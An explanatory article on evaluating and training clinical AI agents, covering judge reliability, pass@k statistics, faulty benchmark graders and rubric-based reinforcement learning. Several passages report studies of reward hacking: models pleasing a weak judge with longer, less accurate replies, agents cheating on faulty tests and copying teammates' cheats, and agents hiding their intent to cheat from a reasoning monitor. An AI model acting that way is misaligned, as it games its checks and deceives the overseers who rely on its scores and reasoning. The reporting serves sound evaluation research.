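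Model judges tend to be stricter than physicians. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a GPT-5 judge agreed with physicians less when scoring what a good reply should contain (AC1 0.768) than when scoring what it should avoid (0.920), because physicians gave credit for the desirable points more readily. In PatientAgentBench, two model judges scored clinical safety on average almost one point lower than clinicians did. A strict judge is safer than a lenient one, but its scores may understate how acceptable physicians would find the replies.

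PatientAgentBench counts two scores as agreeing if they are within one point of each other. Eight clinicians scored a sample of 75 conversations. The average of the two judges' scores agreed with the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality being scored, and clinicians agreed with each other in 63% to 93%. But the pass mark is 3, so a judge's 2 and a clinician's 3 count as agreement even though only the clinician's score is a pass. Vatanparvar and colleagues also used the disagreements to refine their rubrics, so agreement on new conversations could be lower.

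The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two highest-scoring of the ten models tested. The researchers hid the models' names from the judges, but a judge might still favour answers written in its own style. They had tried larger panels, but weaker judges agreed less with clinicians and made the panel less accurate. The best available judges will often be among the models being tested, so a benchmark's developers should at least check the ranking with a judge from another company. JHealthBench-L does this whenever the judge and the tested model have the same developer.

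### Longer replies

If OpenAI's length corrections are accurate, responses that are 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) longer score about 3 points higher on HealthBench Professional and 6 points higher on the original HealthBench. In April, the length-corrected scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on HealthBench Professional were only 1.1 points apart.

Length can also lower a score if the rubric penalizes it. PatientAgentBench includes brevity in its score for conversational quality, and Qwen3-Next-80B failed on conversational quality in nearly a third of its conversations. It often buried medical guidance under stock phrases of reassurance. The effect of length therefore varies between benchmarks, and no single correction could remove it from all of them.

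### What repeated runs show

Researchers estimate pass@k from repeated runs in much the same way as pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With three runs per task, pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one success, and pass^3 is the share with three successes.

GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of PhysicianBench's tasks on average, and 28% on all three attempts. The second figure would be only 9.9% (46.3% cubed) if the tasks were all equally hard for it, but they aren't. Liu and colleagues don't publish the number of successes for each task, but the counts in the middle column below fit their published figures.

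| Successes in three runs | Tasks (reconstruction) | Tasks if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 35 |
| 1 | 13 | 40 |
| 0 | 38 | 15 |

Both distributions give about 139 successes in 300 runs, or 46.3%. In the reconstruction, GPT-5.5 completes most tasks either every time or never. The tasks it completes every time raise pass^3 far above the cube of the average.

The reconstruction also suggests that the published pass@3 of 57.4% is wrong. With 100 tasks, the percentage solved at least once must be a whole number. The published figure fits a different formula, 1 − (1 − c/3)³, where c is the number of successes in three runs. That formula gives a task with one success in three only a 70% chance of at least one success. According to the counts in the table, GPT-5.5 solved 62% of the tasks at least once.

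CHI-Bench shows how much consistency can differ between models with similar average success rates. In utilization management, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 41.3% of runs, solving 10 of the 25 cases every time and 11 at least once. In care management, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 32.0% of runs, solving only two of the 25 cases every time and 16 at least once.

### How much of a lead is chance?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those its designers could have chosen. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62 of PhysicianBench's 100 tasks, but another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily have given a score several points higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is about 52% to 71%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61 tasks, and a one-point difference is too small to show which model is better. Claude Fable 5.1's 16-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is probably real, but if the two results are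 treated as independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report GPT-5.5's score as 46.3 ± 1.2, where the ± 1.2 appears to be the spread among its three runs on the same 100 tasks. The reconstructed counts give an interval of about 38% to 54% once the choice of tasks is included. Chen and colleagues account for the choice of tasks, and their intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.6's best score on CHI-Bench, 28.0%, has an interval from 19.6% to 36.9%, which includes the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

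When two models attempt the same tasks, it is fairer to compare them only on the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. This can detect smaller differences, but it doesn't help if the top models solve nearly the same tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which has 500 tasks. The leaderboard displays ranks 1 to 8, but none of the pairs could be reliably ordered. A hospital should therefore treat models within a few points of each other as tied, and choose between them on cost, privacy or a trial with its own cases. Detecting errors that occur once in a thousand cases requires far larger tests.

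### Audits that found faulty graders

Confidence intervals don't account for grading errors. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is mainly used to check whether an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, and whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with faults of the first kind and seven with faults of the second.

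Their best-known example is the airline part of τ-bench. Some customers make requests that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses also left the database unchanged, and passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent running GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | What Zhu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
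| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent could score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Weak tests inflated scores by 31 percentage points |
| WebArena (using websites) | Faulty text matching inflated scores by 5.2% |

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

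SWE-bench Verified has errors in both directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked at 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. The faults affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any in the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit.

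In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error, where wrong repairs passed. They wrote stronger tests for about half the problems and re-graded patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place.

Stricter tests can create new faults, however. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues' first version included tests, for 53 problems, that depended on details of the original programmer's solution. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their main results. The 62.2% is therefore a better estimate than 78.8%, but it still relies on the new tests being correct.

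SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI first recommended and then abandoned, has had the most thorough repair so far. OpenAI estimated that 30% of its tasks were broken, a figure between the results of two reviews. One review, by investigator agents with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the other, by human engineers, found 249. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then examined all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642.

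| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or its set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task, the instruction told agents to use a folder's name, and two agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The researchers fixed the task by stating that the ending should be removed. In another task, the tests covered so little of a new storage feature that a version that never saved or retrieved anything would pass. The researchers discarded this task because they had decided not to write new tests.

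Whenever the reviewing engineers corrected an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote the program from the new text. The researchers kept the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests. They also changed every task's grader to apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the agent altered can affect the result.

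For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader ran only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection, so the repairs don't mean that two thirds of the original grades were false. But the faults clearly limited the scores. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of the repaired tasks, while the best score in OpenAI's audit of the original was 80.3%. Some of that rise is due to newer models, but no model could have reached 99% while correct work was rejected on so many tasks.

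Clinical benchmarks need audits of this kind too. Eleven physicians reviewed PhysicianBench's tasks before its release, with at least two rounds of review per task on average. That is more review than many benchmarks get, but it can still miss faults. Three engineers had independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found about 82 faulty ones. Many faults show up only when a capable agent does a task correctly and the grader marks it as a failure. Someone then has to read the run and check the grader, and outsiders can do this only if they have the tasks and the grading software. Of the 388 medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* catalogued, only 104 provided enough material for others to re-run them directly.

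## What changes when a benchmark is also used to train models?

A model trained on a benchmark's tasks can learn to exploit any weakness in the grader. Its later scores on similar tasks are also harder to interpret, because it has been trained on that kind of task.

### A round of training in Corecraft

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe such training from start to finish. Corecraft simulates the customer support desk of an online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools for working with them. The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds environments of this kind. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. The training repeats these steps:

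1. The model attempts a task 16 times. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt doesn't affect the others.
2. A model judge compares the final response of each attempt with a rubric that experts wrote for the task.
3. The attempt's reward is the share of criteria it meets. Meeting 6 of 8 gives 0.75.
4. GRPO updates the model's weights to favour the better attempts.
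5. The updated model attempts the next tasks.

In step 4, GRPO judges each attempt against the others at the same task. If attempt i has reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the potassium example, three of the eight attempts succeed, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success therefore has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure has an advantage of −0.77. GRPO raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for the failures, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

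Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt included a pointless search for the patient's blood pressure, training makes that search more likely too. The error averages out only if pointless searches appear about as often in failed attempts.

Partial credit gives GRPO more to learn from. Two failed attempts at a task can meet 5 and 7 of its 8 criteria, and the difference shows which was better. But when Mehta and colleagues tested the trained model, they counted a task as passed only if the attempt met every criterion.

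### Rewards from programs and from rubrics

A program can calculate the reward when there is a reference to compare the result with. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), an agent answers questions about hospital records by writing database queries and short programs. It earns the reward on sound questions by answering correctly, and on deliberately flawed ones only by declining to answer for a valid reason. Training can therefore teach a model to hold back if the designers include cases where it should.

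A reward can also combine several aims. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes an agent that orders tests for a simulated patient, while a second model generates plausible results. The agent's reward is

R = λ₁ × (diagnosis) + λ₂ × (tests ordered) + λ₃ × (few turns).

The weights λ set the rate at which the agent can trade one aim for another. If λ₃ is too large, the agent earns more reward by skipping a test the patient needs.

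For open-ended replies, the reward comes from a rubric, and researchers have tried to reduce the physician time this requires. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics edited by doctors gave better training results than unedited drafts, but general principles drawn from the doctors' rubrics worked about as well on the same 7,034 questions. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reusable criteria were competitive with criteria people wrote for each case.

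Training on rubrics can greatly raise benchmark scores. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes a model built on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Training raised its score on HealthBench Hard from 6.3 to 39.0 out of 100. On the same scale, OpenAI had reported a score of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. Different judges may have graded the two models, but the small one is unlikely to know more medicine. Much of its gain probably comes from learning which kinds of reply score well on a rubric. The model also gained 17 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, so the improvement can't all be style.

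### A medical model that learned to please its judge

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in ways that the task's designers did not intend. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a rubric-trained model's improvement comes from reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, twice on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics, using a different judge each time. The first judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and the second, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. They then scored both trained models on HealthBench, which neither had been trained on.

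| Training step | HealthBench, weaker judge | HealthBench, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Both runs improved the model, but with the weaker judge the model peaked at step 200 and then got worse, while its training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that each judge had newly credited at each check. The whole panel rejected 39% of the weaker judge's new credits early in the run and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

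The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic. In the warfarin example, a judge might give a reply credit for "explains that some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin" when it only mentions both drugs.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training with the stronger judge, the model's replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Frontier models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose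 by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and relevance by 1.10.

The size of this reversal depends on the rubric-free judges' instructions to rate a long reply with several errors below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench questions, where physicians wrote the rubrics and more of the weight penalizes errors, overall quality fell by only 0.24. No physicians compared the replies, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. But the drop in HealthBench scores under the weaker judge doesn't depend on the rubric-free comparison, and it is good evidence that a model can get worse while its reward rises.

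### HealthCraft: one unsafe act cancels the reward

HealthCraft is a simulated emergency department, built by the physician Dent, in which good work can't make up for a dangerous mistake. Dent adapted it from Corecraft, replacing the shop with 3,987 FHIR records, including patients, beds, staff and protocols. The agent has 24 tools: twelve read records, four calculate or check something, six make changes such as placing an order, and two carry out a whole discharge or transfer. The benchmark has 195 tasks with 2,255 criteria, 515 of them safety-critical.

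Many tasks use pairs of conditions that look alike but need different treatment. For example, a heart attack and a tear in the wall of the aorta can both cause severe chest pain. A drug that prevents clotting helps in a heart attack but can be deadly if the aorta is torn, so a typical safety-critical criterion is that the agent did not order such a drug while a tear was still possible.

The reward is the share of criteria met, as in Corecraft, but it falls to zero if the agent fails any safety-critical criterion.

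| Run | Criteria met | Reward | Passes the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 11 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Misses one ordinary criterion | 10 | 0.91 | No |
| Misses five ordinary criteria | 6 | 0.55 | No |
| Misses one safety-critical criterion | 10 | 0 | No |

The agent in the last row did almost everything right but scores lower than the agent that did barely half the work. Dent reports that models often met 10 of 11 criteria and scored zero for the same reason.

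Two models attempted every task three times.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Solved in at least one of three runs | 37.9% | 24.6% |
| Solved in all three runs | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |
| Runs with a safety-critical failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Pass@1 on multi-step workflows | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When Claude avoided a safety-critical failure, it met about 87% of the criteria on average (0.634 / 0.725). The low pass rate therefore reflects many runs that almost passed, as well as dangerous ones. On the multi-step workflows, the models typically met 40% to 60% of the criteria but almost always failed a safety-critical one. These tasks involve many safety-critical decisions, including checks before a transfer, so an agent has many chances to make a mistake.

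### Six faults and an unreliable judge

Dent circulated earlier results before finding six faults in the software. The grader ignored some qualifying details in the criteria. The tool descriptions that agents saw didn't match what the server accepted, so reasonable requests failed. Some patient records lacked links that the tasks needed, and repeated policy text crowded clinical information out of some prompts. A loading fault could replace the library of 370 conditions with just five. The transfer tool marked a transfer complete before the log showed that the receiving hospital had agreed.

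With these faults fixed, GPT-5.4's pass@1 rose from 4.6% to 12.6%, while Claude's fell from 26.8% to 24.8%. Claude still led, although Dent calls this a re-ordering, but its pass rate went from almost six times GPT-5.4's to about twice. This is probably because GPT-5.4 had followed the faulty tool descriptions literally, whereas Claude had responded to error messages by trying something else. That ability is useful, but it isn't what a test of emergency medicine should mostly measure. Dent fixed all six faults together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

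HealthCraft's model judge was also a problem. It grades 63.5% of the criteria and always comes from a different company than the agent's model. For 44 of these criteria, Dent wrote code that checked the log for the required action, then compared 264 of the judge's verdicts with the code's. They disagreed on 63, and in 46 of those the judge had credited an action although the log held no successful call that matched it. These 46 were about 22% of the passes the judge gave in this sample. Dent chose criteria that were easy to turn into code, so the rate for other criteria could differ, and physicians haven't yet settled the disagreements.

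Training with such a judge would reward an agent as much for describing an order as for placing it. Agents already describe orders instead of placing them too often, as the output gap in PhysicianBench shows.

### Why Dent calls the reward unsafe for training

Most HealthCraft tasks require the agent to act, so Dent added ten in which the right decision is mainly to hold back, for example by not ordering a head scan after a minor injury or an opioid for ordinary back pain. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 attempted each task three times. Dent had expected the models to meet about 65% of the criteria, but they met 92.9%. They met 96.2% of the criteria of the form "did not order X".

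High scores like these are harmless in a test, which can include some easy items. In training, Dent argues, they would reward a model for avoiding particular mistakes its developers had already trained out of it, instead of teaching it to judge when restraint is right. An agent that does nothing also meets every "did not" criterion. If a task had six of these and two ordinary criteria that required action, that agent would earn 0.75. The do-nothing agent in τ-bench's airline tasks shows that this concern is realistic.

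GRPO would reduce the effect somewhat. A criterion that all 16 attempts meet adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. But then a model learns nothing from that criterion, and the models did have something to learn. In four of six runs on one task, they gave insulin to a patient whose blood had become acidic from alcohol and starvation, not diabetes. The insulin could have lowered the patient's blood sugar dangerously. In two of six runs on another task, they ordered a clot-dissolving drug for a patient whose low blood sugar looked like a stroke.

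Giving zero reward for safety failures could also stall training. If every attempt at a multi-step workflow fails a safety-critical criterion, every reward is zero, and the model can't learn from the tasks where it most needs to improve. A softer penalty would let the model learn from these tasks but would again let good work partly offset a safety failure. Dent lists comparing hard and soft penalties as future work. HealthCraft also lets an agent that retries an order place it twice without warning, and training might encourage this habit.

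This is a small study by one author. The main results cover two models, and the finding about restraint is based on ten tasks. The confidence intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if three runs of the same task were independent. One figure also conflicts with the reported pass rates of 1.0% and 0.0% on multi-step workflows. Dent writes that neither model ever passed 21 of the 33 workflows, but passes on the other 12 would have produced higher rates. Dent hasn't trained a model on HealthCraft, so the warning is a sound argument that hasn't been tested by experiment.

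### How training over many turns breaks down

*Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) does report training results, for Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model. Its environment has 135 tools and about 3,600 tasks in ten clinical areas. The reward combines accuracy, choice of tools, safety, format and coherence. A critical safety violation, such as a dangerous dose, caps the reward at 0.1, which is almost as strict as HealthCraft's reward of zero.

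Training went wrong in three ways. The model's responses grew until they hit the length limit. The model also made fewer tool calls and wrote long monologues instead. Attempts to steady the training with a *teacher*, a second copy of the model that the first learns to imitate, sometimes made things worse.

| Training method | Accuracy on validation tasks | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 52.6% before training, 62.0% at its peak | Length swung between 7,700 and 10,800 tokens |
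| Teacher replaced at intervals by the current model | Fell from 56.9% to 49.3% | Turns per task fell from 7.65 to 5.52 |
| Gradually updated teacher with hints about the outcome | Fell from 54.5% to 49.0% | 91.7% of responses hit the length limit |
| The same, with a reward that discourages length | 61.1% | 7.0 to 7.4 turns; 5,700 to 9,300 tokens |

The paper traces these failures to a reward that arrives only at the end and gives every step the same credit, so it doesn't show which of seven turns helped. Training may then favor longer responses, since they have more chances to contain the right answer. As the model stops using tools, it has to write even more to make up for the missing information.

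That explanation is plausible, but the clearest collapses happened in the runs with a teacher. GRPO alone was unsteady but reached the highest accuracy of all, so the final method's advantage is steadier behaviour rather than a better peak score. Assigning credit should get harder as clinical conversations get longer. *ResidencyRL* (2026) lists earlier training environments with limits of 10 or 12 turns, while its own environment allows up to 68.

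The trained model also came to depend on its tools. When it had to answer benchmark questions in a single turn, it scored zero, because it had learned to search first and submit its answer through a tool. It had probably kept its medical knowledge. A version trained with GRPO alone did as well as the untrained model when the test compared the probabilities it gave to each answer option.

### Reward hacking with and without training

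Training on a faulty test can make a model cheat often, even if it rarely cheated before. Suppose a programming task has a test that correct code always fails, and one of 16 attempts passes it by cheating. The 15 honest attempts score 0 and the cheat scores 1. GRPO's formula gives the cheat an advantage of +3.87, three times that of a success in the potassium example. The algorithm reinforces a successful cheat more strongly when it is rarer.

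A model can also learn to cheat from other agents without any change to its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. They could instead submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

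Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%).

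Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass without cheating, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The experiments do show that testing one agent alone can miss how the same model behaves when it reads other agents' work. A hospital whose agents share a task log would have reason to test them together.

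Penalising cheating can teach a model to hide its intention to cheat. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who added a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down.

### What held-out tasks can restore

An agent that will order potassium in a hospital benefits from practising that task, so training on it isn't cheating in itself. But after that training, a good score on similar tasks no longer shows that the agent can handle work it hasn't practised. Developers therefore reserve some tasks only for testing.

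The separation matters more as benchmarks become training material. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes researchers turning existing medical benchmarks into training environments by using the benchmarks' success checks as rewards. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15,739 tasks from 17 benchmark sources, gathered in one simulated record system that agents operate by mouse and keyboard. Synthetic Hospital, the chart-reading benchmark, became one of the training sources within about two months of its release.

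Qiao and colleagues trained on tasks from eight sources, then tested on other tasks from those eight and on nine sources held out of training. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-9B beside Mehta and colleagues' results for GLM 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of 108 long tasks in 32 kinds of software.

| Model | Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 | 150 held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
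| GLM 4.6 | τ²-bench, shop tasks | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| GLM 4.6 | Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Held-out tasks from the eight training sources | 6.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Nine other sources | 13.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | PhysicianBench, one of the nine | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both models improved on tasks they hadn't trained on, so they did more than memorize answers, though both gained most on tasks from the sources they had trained on. GLM 4.6 also became more consistent, solving 17.6% of Toolathlon's tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the realism of their environment, but they didn't train a model on a simpler one for comparison.

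Transfer to the nine other sources was uneven, with three of them accounting for about 8 of the 9 points gained in the average. Two of the three ask for predictions, such as whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Since most such patients survive, a model could improve just by predicting survival more often. The third, a set of database questions, appears to use the same patient records as one of the training sources. The score rose by 4.7 points on the first version of MedAgentBench and by 1.3 on the second. The zero on PhysicianBench isn't strong evidence against transfer, because even GPT-6.1 Terra completed only one of the ten PhysicianBench tasks it attempted through this interface.

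How developers divide the tasks between training and testing also matters. Because MedAgentBench's tasks come from only ten templates, a random split would put the potassium order for one patient in training and the same order for another patient in the test. The agent would never have seen the test patient, but it would have practised the dosing rule many times. Holding out whole templates, or all the records from one hospital, would make the test harder and more informative.

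Held-out tasks don't expose a model that has learned to exploit the grader, because the same grader scores them. Mahmoud and colleagues needed different judges to find the problem. On medical questions they had kept out of training, the weaker judge's scores also rose, while the panel's levelled off.

Held-out tasks don't make comparisons between models fair, either. After training, GLM 4.6 matched GPT-5.1's 36.9% on the held-out Corecraft tasks. But GLM 4.6 had practised on 1,000 tasks from the same shop, with the same tools and the same style of rubric, and there is no evidence that GPT-5.1 had. Their equal scores therefore don't imply that they would do equally well at another company's support desk. Clinical leaderboards have the same problem when developers don't disclose which environments they trained on, even if no test answers have leaked.

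Held-out tasks also become less reliable as a developer uses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, all with a true success rate of 37%, and tests each on the same 150 tasks. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 43% on average by luck alone. Publishing that version's score would overstate its ability by about six points, even though it never trained on any of the 150 tasks. A fair estimate would need a separate set of tasks that weren't used to choose the version.

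## How are tasks chosen, and what do they leave out?

Designers decide where to find tasks, then discard some as flawed or too easy. Each decision changes what the score means, and the remaining tasks may be a poor sample of clinical work even if they were kept out of training.

### Where tasks come from

Exam questions are plentiful and come with agreed answers. They also contain everything needed to answer them, whereas clinicians have to gather information step by step, as *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out. The daughter in the earlier example didn't name the antibiotic, but an exam question about bleeding on warfarin probably would.

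Medical journals publish case reports, which describe individual patients in detail and usually include the final diagnosis. Journals tend to choose unusual or instructive cases. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,407 reports from early 2025 into series of questions that follow each patient from the first assessment to later treatment. The researchers aimed for 20 cases from each of 72 disease groups and favoured variety within each group. Rare diseases are therefore well covered, but the average score doesn't reflect the mix of patients in an ordinary clinic.

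Models may also have read the reports during training. GPT-5's accuracy was 45.0% on older cases but nearly 10 points lower on cases published after its training data ended. It may have memorized some of the older cases, or it may have lacked newer medical knowledge, and the comparison can't separate the two. The private diagnostic test in *InclusionMed* has a similar weakness because its 312 cases and their diagnoses come from reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

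De-identified hospital records keep the gaps, irregular data and overlapping diseases of real charts. To protect patients further, Liu and colleagues shifted dates in PhysicianBench's records and changed some personal details and clinical values, and physicians checked that the medical meaning stayed the same. Privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing most such records openly. The records also contain only what staff wrote down. Park and colleagues note that when a model misses a diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the chart was incomplete.

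Tasks drawn from real consultations also include a question that a clinician needed answered. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a safety benchmark from 100 electronic consultations, the same kind of source that PhysicianBench uses, and made 1,000 variants by changing details of the cases. Unlike exam questions, the consultations have missing context and distracting details. But doctors generally request an electronic consultation only when a case is puzzling enough to need a specialist and can wait for a written reply, so these consultations exclude emergencies and most routine visits. Liu and colleagues list other gaps in PhysicianBench, including discharge summaries, medical images and work alongside a patient or colleague.

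Clinicians' chats with AI models show what they ask for in practice, including vague requests, but leave out tasks that clinicians wouldn't think to give a chatbot or wouldn't trust it with. HealthBench Professional contains such chats, but about a third of its cases come from red teaming, in which doctors tried to expose the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder. Red teaming can uncover a failure that might otherwise appear only after thousands of ordinary conversations, though it can't show how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

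Synthetic patients raise no privacy problem, and their designers know the right answers because they built the cases around them. Park and colleagues made the patients in Synthetic Hospital by joining exam questions into longer histories. For example, they combined three questions into the history of a 58-year-old man who has a perforated appendix with septic shock, a diabetic crisis eight months later, and respiratory failure eight months after that. Physicians who reviewed a mix of real and synthetic records told them apart 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. However, the collection keeps the exams' mix of diseases, and Park and colleagues didn't try to match the patient population of a real hospital.

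### How physicians check tasks

In PhysicianBench, a physician reviewed each draft task against a checklist covering the clarity of the instruction, the medical reasoning, the grading criteria and whether the task matched the patient's record. An AI agent turned the physician's comments into edits, and physicians approved or rejected each one. They repeated this cycle until they had approved every change.

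Checking a large benchmark takes a lot of labour. In LiveClin, AI models wrote the questions and filtered out the worst. Then 239 physicians spent about 1,770 hours on the remaining 1,869 cases, at a cost of roughly $42,000. Senior physicians reviewed their colleagues' work, disagreed with it 8.7% of the time, and resolved every disagreement. The reviewers rejected any question with a possible flaw and required the answer to follow from the information given. This requirement keeps out bad questions, but it also tends to exclude cases where a careful doctor would say there isn't enough information.

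Many clinical cases have several acceptable plans. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture, by how far the benefits outweighed the harms. A model can therefore get credit for any of several sound plans. Each action received three ratings on average. For appropriate and inappropriate actions, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

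Some designers check only a sample of the answers. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of obstetric and gynaecological records, three resident physicians reviewed 100 of the 1,500 questions. Together they classed 96 answers as correct, one as incorrect and three as uncertain. The paper estimates that fewer than 5% of all the answers, or fewer than 75, are clearly wrong.

Reviewers who see a proposed answer may accept it too readily. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes one way to reduce this risk. AI agents first looked for errors in the 1,047 test answers of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations. Separate agents then recalculated answers from the patients' notes without seeing the original answers. Each step used five independent runs and a vote.

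### Selecting hard tasks

Many designers also discard easy tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that a task can't distinguish between the leading models if they all pass it or all fail it. Designers wrote 599 candidate tasks for *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of professional accounting work. Leading models did so well on them that the designers kept only the hardest groups.

OpenAI increased the share of the hardest conversations in HealthBench Professional by a factor of 3.5. In a hypothetical benchmark with the same increase, hard cases rise from 10% to 35% of the total. These are the cases that Model A, from the company that built the benchmark, handles badly. Model B comes from another company and has different weaknesses.

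| Model | Score on hard cases | Score on the rest | Average, 10% hard | Average, 35% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 80 | 75 | 62.5 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

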